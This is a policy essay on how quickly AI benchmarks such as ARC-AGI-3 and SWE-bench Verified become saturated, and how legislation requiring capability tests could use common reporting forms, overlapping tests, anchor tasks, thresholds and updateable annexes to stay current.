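ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on 3 September 2026. Eleven weeks later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) covered its successor. According to Cotra, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A developer that released a model every 11 weeks would release about 47 during a ten-year programme.

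Tests last longer than that, but some have gone from hard to nearly solved within months.

| Test | Early result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 | 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24%, 2025 contest | 91%, 2026 contest | 1 year |
| SWE-bench Verified | About a third, August 2024 | 80.9%, February 2026 | 18 months |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems at the time scored below 1%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had two scores, each from a different set-up.

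ARC-AGI-2 uses static puzzles, and its annual contest limits how much computing each team can use. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, running without those limits, had already scored 84.6% by March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software faults. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable version of an older test because people had checked the tasks. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it.

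The best score was then 80.9%. OpenAI had examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole test, had checks that rejected working solutions. A model that fixed every fault might therefore score only about 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in its training data.

Not every test wears out this quickly. The original ARC-AGI dates from 2019, and the best contest entry was still at 53.5% in 2024. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and compared the scores of the best and fifth-best models on each:

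saturation = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

Saturation is about 0.02 when the gap is twice the standard error and 0.78 when it is half the standard error, at which point the test can barely separate the top models. Akhtar and colleagues count anything from 0.7 as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. These included 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

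The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice about how to calculate error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of tasks, so that very large tests would not dominate the results. This treats a 400-task test as if it had 20 tasks. When they used the full number, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence that many tests become saturated than it is of the exact number.

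Keeping a test secret may not keep it useful for much longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference between public and private tests, though they had only four private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation says a developer could beat a secret test without seeing it by having a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then training on the solutions. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 used ARC's usual number codes for colours without being told them. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data.

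### When the law takes longer than the test lasts

An illustrative calculation shows the problem for a law that names a particular test:

useful months under the law = life of the test − its age when the law passes − delay before the duty begins

If a test stays informative for 18 months, and a law requiring it passes on the day the test appears but takes effect 18 months later, the test stops being useful just as the duty to use it begins. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take that long to begin. If the test were already six months old when the law passed, it would be out of date six months before anyone had to use it. With a three-month-old test and a three-month delay, the test would stay useful for 12 months after the law took effect.

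This calculation matters most for tests that compare models. A test that every new model passes can still serve as a minimum requirement, just as a brake test remains useful when all new cars pass it. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can mean models have learned to do the task. A saturated test of dangerous abilities would still show that a model needs safeguards, but not how far the model exceeds the threshold.

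Legislators can't easily solve the problem by guessing how capable models will be when a law takes effect. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about half that, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

### Start with a common reporting format

A government could begin with the reporting form, the part of a standard that goes out of date most slowly. Developers can report the model version, set-up, number of attempts and margin of error for any test, so they could keep using the same form when the tests change.

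GPT-6 Astra's results show why the form should record the test set-up. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests, so either figure alone would mislead a reader. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the higher score to this software, which is only partly fair, since the model scored 62.7% without it.

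Supporters of a mandate would object that developers could still choose flattering tests. Supporters of voluntary adoption would probably accept the form, at least while it was optional. The government could move to the next stage once outside evaluators could use the forms to reproduce most developers' results within the stated margins.

This stage would fail if completed forms left out the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came close to this. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A common form could require such a table, so that readers would at least know how much they had to take on trust.

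### Run the old and new tests together

When a replacement test is ready, developers could report results on both tests for, say, six months. If five developers each released a model every 11 weeks, at least ten models would have both scores. Evaluators could then check whether the new test can distinguish between models that the old one no longer can.

Supporters of voluntary adoption would object to paying for two tests. ARC Prize's standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000, a small expense for a frontier developer, but tests that need expert graders or laboratory work would cost much more. People who want several measures might want to make this stage permanent.

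The overlap may never end, as happened with pounds and kilograms on British market stalls, and each developer may advertise whichever score is higher. When the overlap begins, the government should therefore announce the last day of the old test. It could end the overlap once enough models have scores on both tests to show how the scores relate.

### How anchor tasks link two versions

Running both the old and new tests in full on an older model isn't always possible, because its developer may have withdrawn it before the new test appears. Test designers can instead put some of the same tasks, called anchors, in both versions. School examiners use this method to compare pupils who sat different exam papers.

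In the invented example below, each version has 100 tasks, including the same 20 anchors. Model P was tested only on the old version and Model Q only on the new one.

| | Version taken | Whole test | Anchors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | Old | 60% | 10 of 20 |
| Model Q | New | 50% | 15 of 20 |

Q has the lower total, but it did better on the tasks that both models attempted. P passed one anchor for each one it failed, and Q passed three for each failure, so Q's odds of success were three times as high. If the same ratio holds for the other tasks, the evaluator can estimate what each model would have scored on the version it didn't take:

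Q on the old version: odds of 3 × (60 / 40) = 4.5, or about 82%

P on the new version: odds of (50 / 50) / 3 = 1/3, or 25%

The new version is therefore much harder. A regulator that required extra safeguards at 60% on the old version should require them at about 25% on the new one.

Twenty anchors are too few for a real threshold, since the margin of error on Q's 15 passes is about 19 percentage points either way. With 100 anchors it would be about 8.5. Anchors can also leak. If Q had passed five of its anchors only because it had seen the answers, it would be about as capable as P, and the right threshold on the new version would be about 45%. A regulator that didn't know about the leak would set the threshold at 25% and impose safeguards on much weaker models than it intended.

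The anchors also need to be moderately difficult, because tasks that every model passes can't be used to compare the versions. Test designers would have to replace some anchors each time, and errors would build up. If each link had an independent error of 5 points, a chain of four links would have an error of about 10 points.

### Make one procedure compulsory

After the overlap, the government could require every frontier developer to run the current version with a specified set-up. It should first check that independent testers get similar scores for the same model and that there are enough evaluators to test every release.

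Developers would probably fight over which test set-up to require. Faisal reports that on ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. But with software that preserves its reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. A rule that named one set-up could therefore determine which company came first. Supporters of voluntary adoption would say this is why the government shouldn't choose, while people who want several measures would ask for both scores. Requiring both scores would be sensible here.

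A compulsory procedure would fail if scores rose while the problems it was supposed to detect stayed as common in real use, or if nobody could write the next version in time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a "benchmark treadmill", in which more and more of a test's tasks become uninformative as models improve. New tasks have to come from people who work near the limit of human ability in their subject and can produce answers that others can check. A law can set the date for a new test but can't guarantee that these people will be available.

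Regulators could get more use out of old tasks by scoring them more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on easy questions in related groups of four. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently within a group.

Tasks that require judgment may also last longer as tests, because developers find it harder to train models on work that a computer can't mark. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. But human graders are more likely to disagree about such tasks, so the tasks are less suitable for a legal requirement.

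### Add a threshold last

The last stage would be a threshold in a common unit, such as a score on a capability index above which a model needs extra safeguards. The government would need evidence that equal scores mean about the same thing from one version to the next, and that models above the line are more dangerous than those below it. People who think AI isn't ready for a common unit would object most strongly to this stage, and on present evidence they would be right.

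A threshold can also end up covering the wrong models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using an open model, one graphics card and no internet access. A threshold of 50% on that test would have been far above every frontier model in March, but by December it would have covered a contest entry. This would be a useful warning if the ability were dangerous, but if the score were only a rough sign of danger, the regulator would spend its time on harmless systems.

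The main weakness of the sequence is delay. If each of the first three stages took nine months, the threshold would come after 27 months, by which time each developer would have released about ten more models. A government would therefore need separate powers to act on an urgent finding, such as evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon, without waiting for a common unit. If it had such evidence, it could also set an interim threshold on a single named test.

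### Keeping the law current

A legislature can avoid writing one test permanently into law in at least three ways.

| Method | How the test changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Name a procedure for choosing the test | A named body publishes a new version | Developers have little warning of what they must do |
| Put the test in an updateable annex | A regulator amends the annex without a new Act | Each amendment may take months |
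| Set a review date | The test lapses unless the regulator renews it | The test may lapse before a replacement is ready |

Naming a procedure is the fastest option. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* shows a private tester doing something similar. The company's main index uses nine tests, and its website lists another fourteen as "legacy", including older versions of some current ones. A private company can change its list whenever it likes, but a developer that faces a fine needs notice of changes. Three months' notice would take up a sixth of the life of a test that lasts 18 months.

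An annex gives legislators more control. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold and add benchmarks without a new Act. But the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Even three months is longer than the 11 weeks between OpenAI's two releases.

A review date guards against neglect, but the right date is hard to know in advance. ARC-AGI-3 would have needed a review after six months, while the original ARC-AGI could have gone for years without one. A better rule would set a latest date for review and require an earlier one if the top models became statistically indistinguishable, using a measure like that of Akhtar and colleagues.

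The three methods work best together. The Act would contain the duty to test, the annex would name the current version of the evaluation standard and its expiry date, and the regulator would follow a published procedure to replace that version. Legislators would have to trust the regulator with a lot of power, and developers would have a strong incentive to influence each new version.

### Judging whether adoption has worked

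Most standards bodies don't track the effects of the standards they publish, as Lane noted in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2024). NIST commissioned a fuller proposal, Lane's *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), which traces a standard's effects through five steps. Inputs such as experts' time support activities such as drafting, which produce an output, the published standard. The outcome is its use, and the goals are results such as faster innovation and trustworthy AI systems. By this scheme, Brazil's metric law of 1862 was an output, and its main outcome, the use of metric units, took about seventy years.

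Lane suggests several signs of adoption, including downloads, citations, surveys, and checks of whether companies' published material follows the standard. Downloads are weak evidence, since a company can download a document and ignore it. There are only about five frontier developers, so a regulator could read all their reports.

To find out whether the standard made a difference, evaluators also need to estimate what would have happened without it. Lane warns against comparing only before and after, because other things change too. Comparing companies that adopt a standard with those that don't can also mislead, since the most careful companies may adopt it first. And five developers are too few for a reliable statistical comparison.

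A regulator could get around this by introducing the standard one subject at a time. For example, it might start with hacking tests and leave biology tests for later, then measure how much two evaluators' scores for the same model differ.

| | Average gap before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, with the standard | 12 points | 5 points | −7 |
| Biology tests, without it | 11 points | 9 points | −2 |

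Evaluators were improving anyway, so the best estimate is that the standard reduced the gap by 5 points, not 7. If some of them had also started using the hacking standard's methods in biology, the standard's true effect would be larger than 5 points. The regulator would need to collect baseline figures before the standard took effect, and Lane recommends having independent outsiders do the evaluation.

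Closer agreement between evaluators doesn't prove that AI has become safer. Lane notes that agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to produce benefits, though effects may appear sooner in AI. Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because a good reporting rule could raise the number of known incidents while the true number falls. A regulator could learn more in the short term by recording how often a test result led a developer to delay a release, add a safeguard or fix a fault.
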